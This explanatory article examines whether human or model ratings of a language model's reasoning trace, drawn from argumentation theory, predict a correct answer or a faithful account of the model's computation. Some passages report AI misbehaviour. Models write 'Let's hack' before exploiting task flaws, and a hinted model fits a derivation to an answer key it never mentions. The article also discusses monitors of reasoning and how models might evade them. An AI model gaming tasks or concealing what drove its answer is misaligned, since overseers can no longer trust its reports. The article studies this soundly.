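# Does the argument quality of a model's reasoning trace predict correctness or faithfulness?

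## Reasoning traces, correct answers and faithful accounts

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. People and other models rate these traces, sometimes by criteria that argumentation scholars devised for human arguments, such as whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and together sufficient for the conclusion. A high rating could mean that the answer is correct, that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, or merely that the trace reads well.

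### Why models write out their reasoning

The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed eight worked examples with intermediate steps before a new question, and large models then wrote out their own steps. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Two controls suggest that the written steps contributed to some of this gain. Accuracy was about the same as without a trace when the model printed a row of dots in place of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer.

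There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which passes each token (a word or part of one) through a fixed number of layers. Some problems need a number of successive steps that varies with the problem, and a single pass can't accommodate them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing lets a model record a partial result and base its next step on it.

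Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this working memory and distinguish the need to think out loud from the tendency to do so. On a hard enough task, some of the computation has to pass through the trace, but on an easy sum the model may have the answer before it writes a word and produce the trace only because it tends to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

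In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For reasoning models, the score typically depends only on the final answer, so nothing rewards a trace for being an accurate record of how the model reached that answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that training shapes the trace to help produce a high-reward output, and that because the trace is in ordinary language, it can look like a complete account of the computation without being one.

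### Who rates traces, and for what

The most direct way to rate the steps of a reasoning trace is to have people do it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as those that were subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. The labellers produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, a scale that few projects can pay for.

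One substitute is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on the human labels. It estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the score for the whole solution was the product of those probabilities, so three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would earn about 0.41. The labels need not come from people. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish training data on whether a step is valid from training data on how often attempts that continue from the step reach the right answer. A process reward model trained on the second kind learns to predict success, so a correlation between its scores and correct answers reveals little about reasoning.

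The other substitute is a judge, a language model that is prompted to rate or check another model's text and needs no special training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) prompts its judge to check the reasoning step by step and list any errors, "even if the final answer is correct". Judges and process reward models have become harder to tell apart, since many of the newer process reward models, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) review in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write a critique before they give a score. A process reward model also need not be large to beat a strong judge. The one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has only four billion parameters, yet it beat prompted judges as strong as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus on ProcessBench, a test of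 finding wrong steps, though it trailed OpenAI's o1-mini.

Developers use the ratings to pick answers, train models and oversee them. Picking answers is the simplest use. Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of a test set, more than majority voting or a reward model trained only on final answers.

In training, the rating becomes the reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to grade proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1 and used its grades to train a second model to write proofs. They did this partly because a model can reach a right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", which a reward based only on answers cannot detect. Any reward must be, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task".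 This is a stricter requirement than that the rating be accurate on traces a model wrote before training.

For oversight, a monitor reads the trace for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues list cases where models wrote phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. The final answer may not matter at all for this purpose, but the monitor is useful only to the extent that the trace is related to what the model does next.

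### One word problem and four traces

Four properties need separate names. *Correctness* is whether the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. *Trace validity* is whether every step written in the trace is true and follows from what precedes it. *Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the trace looks to a reader, so it depends on the reader as well as the text.

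The four traces below all answer the same problem. A bakery bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 38 rolls and gives 4 more to a neighbour. How many rolls remain? The correct answer is 18. Because the traces are invented, we can stipulate what the model did internally, which nobody can determine from the text of a real model's trace.

A sound trace:

> 5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls. The bakery parts with 38 + 4 = 42 of them. That leaves 60 − 42 = 18.

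If the model did work this way, using each written result to get the next, then the trace has all four properties. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. If someone changes 42 to 43 and the model, continuing from there, answers 17, it was using that step.

A tidy trace on a false premise:

> 5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls. The 38 rolls that left the shop include the 4 for the neighbour. That leaves 60 − 38 = 22.

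The arithmetic is correct and the order is clear, but in the problem the bakery gives away 4 *more* rolls, so the second sentence is false and the answer is wrong. (Lee and Hockenmaier would call this a failure of groundedness, meaning agreement with the question, and reserve "validity" for the inferences between steps. Trace validity as defined above covers both.) The trace may still be faithful. If the model misread the question and calculated from its misreading, the trace accurately records its mistake. Real examples of convincing traces with wrong answers are easy to find. Lightman and colleagues searched for solutions that their best process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because labels on those were the most informative.

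A muddled trace with the right answer:

> Trays, 12 each, so 50. Sold some, 38, which is 22. The neighbour, 4. So 18.

A trace that says 5 × 12 = 50 and 50 − 38 = 22 contains two errors that cancel, since 5 × 12 is 60 and 60 − 38 is 22. If the model computed 60 internally but wrote 50, which would explain the 22, the trace is invalid, unfaithful and unconvincing, even though the answer is right. How often a trace is invalid but its answer is right depends heavily on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led to right answers on school-level problems and found only 2 unsound. For the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers.

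The hinted trace needs no new text. Suppose that the model, left to itself, answers 22. Someone then adds a line to the prompt stating that the answer key gives 18, and the model writes:

> 5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls. The bakery parts with 38 + 4 = 42 of them. That leaves 60 − 42 = 18.

This trace is word for word the same as the sound one, so every step is true and the answer is right. But the model took 18 from the answer key in the prompt and fitted a derivation to it, without mentioning the key. It still answers 18 when 42 is changed to 43, but answers 21 when the key is changed to 21. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives a real example, in which a small Llama model first got an algebra problem wrong. When given a hint towards the right option, it produced a coherent derivation of that option without mentioning the hint.

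| Trace | Correct answer | Valid | Faithful (by stipulation) | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| False premise | no | no | yes | yes |
| Muddled | yes | no | no | no |
| Hinted | yes | yes | no | yes |

The hinted trace is clearly unfaithful only because of how the example is set up. A hint might instead prompt the model to look again, notice the word "more", and then calculate 18. The trace would still leave out the hint, but the answer would depend on the written steps. Nwadike and colleagues report a similar objection from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many tests of faithfulness require a trace to mention every influence on the answer, and so mistake an incomplete account for one that had no effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) makes a related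 distinction between whether a reader can check a trace and whether the answer depends on it. A trace can have either property without the other.

### Two measures of agreement

Researchers can measure how well ratings "track" a property with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) checked how often consecutive sentences of a trace contradict each other and found no significant correlation between that kind of coherence and accuracy across 28 model-dataset pairs. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, since an easy problem tends to produce both a neat trace and a right answer.

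AUROC suits questions with a yes or no answer. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has 0.5, according to SLDS LMU's university slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning*.

Suppose a judge rates the bakery traces out of ten, giving the sound trace 9, the hinted trace 9 because its text is identical, the false-premise trace 8 and the muddled trace 3. For correctness, the judge ranks two of the three traces with right answers above the one with a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.67. For faithfulness, the judge gets two of four comparisons right, one wrong and one tied, so the AUROC is 0.63 with the tie counted as half. For validity, the AUROC is 1 because both valid traces outrank both invalid ones, though the false-premise trace is only one point behind. Four traces can't prove anything,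 but they illustrate how the same ratings can look excellent or barely better than chance, depending on the property being predicted.

### Three hypotheses

If ratings track correctness, then among several traces for the same question, the better-rated ones should end in the right answer more often. But a capable model used as the rater can solve the bakery problem itself and mark the trace down because 22 is wrong, without evaluating the argument. Its rating would then predict correctness without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

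If ratings instead track faithfulness, they should be lower when the answer came from something other than the written steps, and higher when changing a step changes the answer. The sound and hinted traces show, without any experiment, that this can't hold in every case, since a rater who sees only the trace can score two identical texts differently only by chance. Unfaithful traces might still differ in wording from faithful ones on average. Angdembay and colleagues found some support for this. A judge that read the question and the model's full response, but not the correct answer, reached an AUROC of 0.782 at identifying traces that human annotators had labelled unfaithful. Some of that performance came from noticing wrong answers, which were more often labelled unfaithful.

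The remaining hypothesis is that ratings track persuasive form (clear order, fluent sentences, a confident conclusion). Argumentation scholars call an argument's power to persuade its audience "effectiveness" and distinguish it from "cogency", which concerns the premises and what they support. If raters respond to form, they should rate the false-premise trace nearly as high as the sound one and the muddled trace low, whatever the traces' answers. Under this hypothesis, a model rewarded for high ratings should also learn to write traces that get higher ratings without getting more answers right.

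These hypotheses can all be partly true. They are hard to distinguish on ordinary traces, because a model that has solved a problem will often also write the solution out in good order. Distinguishing them requires unusual conditions, such as a planted hint, an altered step, or a training run that rewards the rating itself.

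## Argument-quality ratings and how far raters agree

Argumentation scholars worked out what makes an argument good, and measured how far raters agree about it, well before anyone rated a model's reasoning trace. Agreement matters because a rating can't strongly predict anything else if two careful people disagree on it.

### Three criteria for a good argument

Few everyday arguments meet the standard of formal logic, which requires the conclusion to follow necessarily from the premises. The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed three looser criteria, which Stab and Gurevych (2017) apply to student writing in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*. Premises are *acceptable* if they are undisputed facts or common knowledge, *relevant* if each one counts for or against the claim, and *sufficient* if together they give enough evidence to accept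 or reject it.

Raters judge acceptability and relevance for each premise, but sufficiency for all the premises together. An argument with two good reasons and a digression can therefore be sufficient even though one premise is irrelevant. Stab and Gurevych illustrate insufficiency with a student who claims that tourism harms natural habitats and supports this with the damage to the Great Barrier Reef. Most readers would accept that the example is true and relevant, but one reef isn't enough evidence for a claim about natural habitats in general.

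The three criteria leave out style and the speaker's reputation. According to Johnson and Blair, these can disguise a bad argument but can't improve its logic.

### The taxonomy of argument quality

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) combined these criteria with older work on rhetoric and debate into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, including an overall score. The three main dimensions are cogency (the argument's logic), effectiveness (its power to persuade) and reasonableness (its contribution to settling a dispute). "Local" sub-dimensions concern the premises and conclusion of a single argument, and "global" ones concern the wider debate.

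| Dimension | An argument has this quality if... |
|---|---|
| **Cogency** | its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| Local acceptability | each premise is rationally worth believing |
| Local relevance | each premise helps to support or undermine the conclusion |
| Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| **Effectiveness** | it wins the audience over, or strengthens their existing agreement |
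| Credibility | it makes the author seem worth believing |
| Emotional appeal | it arouses feelings that make the audience more receptive |
| Clarity | its language is correct and unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression |
| Appropriateness | its language suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| Arrangement | the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in a proper order |
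| **Reasonableness** | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts |
| Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the choice of arguments and their manner |
| Global relevance | it offers something that helps people reach a final conclusion |
| Global sufficiency | it answers the counterarguments that one could expect |

This scheme uses acceptability instead of truth because the truth of a premise in a debate is often unclear. Cogency therefore depends partly on the audience. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and that execution violates it. The argument is clear and its logic seems sound, but some people would reject the first premise, especially if a particular case had upset them.

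### Applying the criteria to a trace

In the bakery trace that wrongly ended in 22, both premises (60 rolls baked, and 38 gone including the neighbour's 4) are relevant to the conclusion. They are also sufficient, because anyone who grants them must accept that 22 remain. The trace fails only on acceptability, because the second premise is false. A rater who skims the problem could easily miss the error and rate the trace fully cogent.

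A trace can also fail on sufficiency alone:

> 5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls. The bakery parted with most of them. That leaves 18.

Here the premises are true and relevant and the answer is right, but the premises would support 10 or 25 equally well. Adding the sentence "Rolls keep best in a paper bag" would introduce an irrelevant premise without changing anything else.

The criteria apply differently to mathematical traces than to debates. A rater can usually check whether a premise is true, so there is little reason to judge only whether it is acceptable. Sufficiency becomes nearly all-or-nothing, because a calculation either gives the stated result or doesn't. The conclusion of one step also becomes a premise of the next, so raters can count the same error differently. If a trace states that 38 + 4 = 43 and then subtracts 43 from 60, one rater could count a single insufficient step,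 while another could count an insufficient step followed by an unacceptable premise, and their scores could differ as a result.

The criteria that Lee and Hockenmaier found in research on traces are similar but not identical to those for arguments. Groundedness, or agreement with the question, is close to acceptability, and the validity of a step is close to sufficiency. Their nearest equivalent to relevance is *utility*, which measures whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer. A step that supports a wrong conclusion is relevant in the taxonomy's sense but has no utility, so a utility score already depends on correctness. They also list *coherence*, which is missing if a step adds 42 to 16 and no earlier step shows where the 42 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier consider this criterion inherently subjective, and they cite two research groups that disagreed over whether the same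 trivial step was necessary.

Some dimensions barely apply to a trace. An arithmetic solution makes no emotional appeal, and it has no opponent to rebut, so global sufficiency has no direct equivalent. The closest equivalent would be considering another reading of the question ("do the 38 include the neighbour's 4?") and rejecting it. Credibility is also a doubtful fit because the author has no reputation to establish, though a trace can still sound authoritative. Clarity and arrangement are easy to apply to traces.

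Rubrics for traces tend to leave out persuasion and debate, although some researchers have scored traces using Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which includes warrants and rebuttals. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instead has a judge score each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. The judge also receives the correct answer, so its scores aren't independent evidence that good reasoning leads to correct answers. The term "faithfulness" also needs care, because researchers most often use it to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, as Lee and Hockenmaier note.

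### How far three experts agreed

To test their taxonomy, Wachsmuth and colleagues had raters apply it to real arguments. In a pilot, seven of the authors scored 20 online comments on all 15 dimensions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

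An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When scores are ordered, a two-point disagreement lowers alpha more than a one-point disagreement. In the pilot, alpha was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension, even though the raters had helped write the definitions.

After discussing the results and refining the guidelines, three of the authors scored 320 texts from online debate portals. The texts covered 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, with ten for each side of each issue. The raters gave over 14,000 scores on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The published results cover the 304 texts that all three raters agreed were arguments.

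For each dimension, Wachsmuth and colleagues report alpha for the two raters who agreed most. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, later calculated alpha for all three raters, and it was lower on every dimension.

| Dimension | Alpha, best pair | Alpha, all three | All three gave the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 40.1% |
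| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 27.0% |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 32.6% |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 37.2% |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 42.1% |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 17.4% |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 41.4% |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 44.7% |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 44.1% |

Global sufficiency shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. The raters gave identical scores more often on this dimension than on any other, but its alpha was among the lowest. Few of the texts rebutted any counterargument, so the majority score was 1 for 231 of the 304, and raters who nearly always give a 1 will often match by chance.

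Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three raters agreed on between 87.5% and 98% of texts, depending on the dimension. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since at least two of three people picking at random from three scores would agree 78% of the time, and more often if they favoured one score.

Three experts gave one text in favour of banning plastic bottles a 3, a 2 and a 1 for effectiveness. The expert who gave the 1 also scored the text a point below the others on several other dimensions, so part of the disagreement came from how strict each expert was. Raters also disagree because they interpret a text differently. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes a post that defended censorship because without it people might challenge the beliefs of "Our Leader". One linguist took the post literally and gave it 1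 out of 5 for effectiveness, while another took it as irony and gave it 5.

Such results are normal for the field. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* and found that agreement is generally moderate, which researchers usually attribute to the subjectivity of the task. They argue that several assessments of an argument can be valid at once, and that datasets should keep each rater's scores instead of merging them. This reasoning is strong for debates about censorship but weaker for a mathematical trace, because two raters who disagree about whether a calculation is right can't both be correct. It still applies to judgements about whether a step is clear or necessary.

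### Logic scores and persuasion scores

The experts who rated the 2017 corpus seldom gave an argument a high score for cogency and a low one for effectiveness, or the reverse, though they should be able to if the two qualities are different. Wachsmuth and colleagues correlated each expert's cogency scores with the same expert's effectiveness scores, and the average correlation across the three experts was 0.81. Both qualities also correlated strongly with overall quality, at 0.84 for cogency and 0.81 for effectiveness.

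Theory predicts a high correlation, since giving people good reasons is one way to persuade them. The other correlations offer some support for this explanation. Effectiveness correlated at 0.73 with local sufficiency, but at only 0.54 with arrangement, 0.48 with credibility, 0.35 with clarity and 0.31 with emotional appeal. The experts' effectiveness scores were therefore more closely related to their judgements about evidence than to their scores for any of the rhetorical qualities that supposedly make up effectiveness.

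Alternatively, each expert may have formed a general impression of a text and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. A correlation can't rule this out. Lauscher and colleagues found that even raters with advanced degrees in linguistics had trouble telling the 15 dimensions apart, so they reduced the scores to the three main dimensions plus overall quality. On either explanation, a high cogency score in this corpus gives little assurance that the rater judged the argument's logic separately from its persuasiveness.

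Length may also influence the scores. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' scores from features of the text. A model that used only measures of length, such as counts of words and sentences, predicted overall quality with an average error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.37 for a model that used all eight types of feature and 0.45 for always guessing the average. Wachsmuth and Werner concluded that this result calls the validity of the scores into question, although longer arguments may really be better because they have room for more evidence.

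Experts seem less influenced by length. In the data that Lauscher and colleagues collected from question-and-answer, debate and review sites, length correlated with cogency ratings at 0.49 to 0.57 for crowd workers but only 0.13 to 0.23 for linguists. Model traces vary greatly in length, so a rater who judges as the crowd workers did could end up mostly rewarding long ones.

### Sufficiency as a yes-or-no question

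Stab and Gurevych obtained much better agreement on sufficiency. Three annotators labelled 433 paragraphs from student essays as sufficient or insufficient and agreed 91% of the time. Their alpha was 0.77, or 0.82 for the best pair. The best pair in the 2017 corpus reached only 0.44 on local sufficiency. An alpha of 0.77 with 9% disagreement implies that annotators would have disagreed about 38% of the time by chance.

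The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has tested these differences separately. A yes-or-no label spares raters the decision between "medium" and "high", but this can't fully explain the higher agreement, because alpha already corrects for the greater chance of accidental agreement with two options. The annotators who gave yes-or-no labels also judged one criterion instead of 15, so an overall impression was less likely to dominate their ratings. They had prepared by working through 20 arguments together and resolving their differences, using guidelines that the researchers had developed on 64 others. Nearly every paragraph they labeled contained exactly one argument, while debate posts can be rambling or sarcastic.

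Many of the remaining disagreements were over paragraphs with a modal verb in the claim. A single example is enough to show that television *can* harm communication skills, but annotators tended to overlook the word "can" and mark the paragraph insufficient. Vague quantities also caused disagreement, as in the claim that cities offer "many" opportunities. One annotator marked far fewer arguments as insufficient than the others did, particularly when there were many premises, which suggests that length affects even a judgement as narrow as sufficiency.

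When rating traces, it helps to ask narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether a particular step in a physics solution contains an error.

### Language models as raters

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both long superseded, score the 2017 corpus on every dimension at least three times. PaLM 2's scores were nearly identical across runs when it gave only a score, with an overall alpha of 0.98 or 0.99, but alpha fell to about 0.77 when it also had to explain the score. GPT-3.5's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.78. The three human experts' overall alpha for agreement with one another was 0.40.

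Repeated runs of one model are not independent raters, and a person who scored the same text three times would probably be consistent too. Comparing models with people is more useful, but Mirzakhmedova and colleagues did so only for texts that all three experts, or all three novices in a separate group of students, had scored the same. For cogency, the experts were unanimous on 122 texts. Alpha between PaLM 2 and the human raters reached 0.71 on the best dimensions, but GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts about sufficiency. Agreement would probably have been lower on the texts that divided the experts.

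Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also report that adding PaLM 2's ratings to the experts' improved agreement. Adding one run lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, but adding five raised it to 0.50. However, adding copies of a rater that always agrees with itself will eventually raise alpha even if its scores are poor. Adding five runs of GPT-3.5 also raised alpha slightly, to 0.42, although adding one lowered it to about 0.3.

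*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of arguments on the same topic, rather than scoring each argument alone, and chose the stronger one or a tie separately for logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Crowd workers had already judged all 13,952 pairs, which were drawn from 1,271 arguments.

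Ocampo and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument twice as strong as another should therefore win two comparisons out of three. Of the models, Llama-70B with three example comparisons in its prompt best matched the human judgements. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the coefficient, and it made the same choice as the crowd worker in 53% of pairs.

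The 53% figure compares with 36% for random guessing among the three options and 46% to 48% for giving the same answer every time. Ocampo and colleagues call the agreement moderate because Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.493. But they also report a kappa of about 0.29 for random guessing, which should be close to zero on the usual definition, so 0.493 can't be read on the usual scale. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so the data don't show how often a second person would have agreed with the first. Ocampo and colleagues also acknowledge that the models were not the newest available.

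The results were nearly the same for all three qualities. Llama-70B's correlation with the human ranking was 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that the three are equally difficult to judge. The correlations would also be similar if the model, the crowd workers or both made much the same judgement whichever quality they were rating. The prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other qualities, and Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have rated an argument's logic by how confident the argument sounded.

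Raters still disagree when stronger models write the arguments, at least about persuasiveness. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts compared pairs of legal arguments that recent models had written for the same side of a case, and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both experts and the model judges ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while neither expert ranked them last, so the model judges apparently responded to something the experts did not consider important.

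### How disagreement weakens a correlation

Suppose that researchers have people rate traces for cogency and find only a weak correlation with correct answers. Cogency might have little to do with correctness, or the ratings might be too noisy to reveal the connection. Classical test theory offers a way to estimate the effect of noise. It treats each rating as a true score plus random error, and defines *reliability* as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the true scores. If the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true scores, then

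observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

This example assumes that one expert's cogency ratings have a reliability of 0.44, the best pair's alpha, and that correctness has a reliability of 1 because the answer key contains no mistakes. Even if true cogency predicted correctness perfectly, researchers would observe a correlation of √0.44, or about 0.66. If the true correlation were 0.6, they would observe about 0.40.

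Averaging over several raters helps, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters who each have reliability ρ:

reliability of the average = *k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Averaging three raters at 0.44 gives a reliability of 1.32 ÷ 1.88, or about 0.70, which raises the ceiling to √0.70, or about 0.84. Faithfulness is harder to study this way because it has no answer key and its labels also contain errors. If those labels had a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling for the same three-rater average would fall to about 0.59.

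These figures are approximate because alpha only roughly measures reliability. If one rater is consistently a point stricter than another, alpha falls, but each rater's scores correlate with correctness just as well, so alpha can make ratings look noisier than they are. Using only the two experts who agreed most makes ratings look less noisy. With the alpha of 0.38 for all three experts, the ceilings fall to about 0.62 for one rater and 0.80 for the average of three.

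The assumption that errors are unrelated is a more serious problem, and the 2017 corpus gives reason to doubt it. Cogency and effectiveness had alphas of 0.44 and 0.45, so by the formula the two sets of scores should correlate at no more than about 0.44. They actually correlated at 0.81, and alpha would have to understate reliability by nearly half to explain the gap. More likely, the errors were related because the same person gave both scores. An expert who rated an argument's logic more generously than the others did probably also rated its persuasiveness more generously.

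Raters can share errors too, and averaging does not remove those. Three people who all favour long traces would agree closely, and their average would reliably measure length. The problem is most extreme with repeated runs of a single model. PaLM 2's alpha of 0.98 for cogency would put the ceiling at 0.99 even if its consistent scores had nothing to do with cogency.

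## What theory says a rating of the text can reveal

Even if raters agreed perfectly, their ratings could reflect only what a reader can learn from a trace. Reading a trace can reveal different amounts about correctness and faithfulness.

### Cogent arguments with false conclusions

Classical logic has a stricter standard than cogency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains, an argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises really are true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion. A cogent one might not, because its premises only have to be acceptable to the audience. Suppose a model is asked how many days February 1900 had:

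> Years divisible by four are leap years. 1900 is divisible by four. So February 1900 had 29 days.

Most people would accept the first premise as common knowledge, and the conclusion follows, so the argument is cogent to anyone who has never heard that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Under that rule, the right answer is 28. Outside mathematics, an argument can also reach a false conclusion from true premises, as when a patient's symptoms give good reason to diagnose a common disease but the patient has a rare one.

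Ralph Johnson, who helped devise the three criteria for cogency, came to think that leaving out truth was a mistake. In *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998), he argues that people who reject truth as a requirement still rely on it. For example, they call two premises inconsistent when the premises can't both be true. Tindale (2003), in *The Truth about Orangutans*, quotes Johnson's complaint that informal logicians had "been persuaded by rhetorical values". Bondy (2010), in *Truth and Argument Evaluation*, replies that truth is the aim of arguing but can't be a test of premises, because people can only judge premises by what they have reason to believe. Someone who objects that a premise is false needs a reason for thinking so, and that reason already makes the premise unacceptable.

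Both sides agree that an acceptable premise can be false. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whom Johnson cites, called truth an onlooker's concept that presupposes a God's-eye view. A researcher with an answer key has something like that view, but the rater usually doesn't. Any correlation between cogency ratings and correct answers therefore depends on the raters' knowledge as well as the traces, and it should weaken on subjects where the model is more accurate than the rater.

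Trace validity is the equivalent of an argument's soundness. If a rater could check it perfectly, every trace that passed would end in the right answer. But small doubts about individual steps add up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 82%.

### One text from two systems

A rater who knew everything about arithmetic could establish that a bakery trace is valid, because validity depends on the text and the facts. The rater still couldn't tell whether the trace is faithful, because that depends on how the text relates to a computation the rater can't see. The sound and hinted traces showed this, since their text was identical.

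The same problem arises without hints. For any faithful trace, an engineer could build a second system that stores the question, trace and answer and prints them on request without doing any of the reasoning. The text would be identical, so even a better rubric or rater couldn't distinguish the copy from the original.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness in explanations of language models' outputs in general. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by comparing explanations with answers or reasons supplied by people, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake has to describe the mistake.

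They illustrate the danger with an invented system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. Plausibility would predict correctness very well, but users would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers.

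Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement is probably too strict in one respect, because reading a trace can sometimes show that it is unfaithful. If a trace concludes that 17 rolls remain and the model then answers 18, something not shown in the trace must have affected the answer. But a trace whose conclusion matches the answer could still be unfaithful, as the stored one is.

The argument also doesn't establish how often real models behave like the second system. If they rarely did, a reader could trust most traces without being able to verify any one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves oppose treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and so will misdescribe the model on some inputs. They suggest asking for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

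### Tasks that require written steps

One answer is that a trace is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached its answer without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this argument to *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025). Emmons and colleagues observed that earlier demonstrations of misleading traces used tasks the model could do without writing anything. On such tasks, the trace could be a "post-hoc rationalization for an answer the model has already computed internally". They argued that when the model needs the trace, a monitor can see what the model is doing.

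Proofs about transformers support the premise that some tasks require written steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems, those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can.

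That result concerns what some transformer could do. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a limit on every transformer, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach. If someone replaces a model's trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling.

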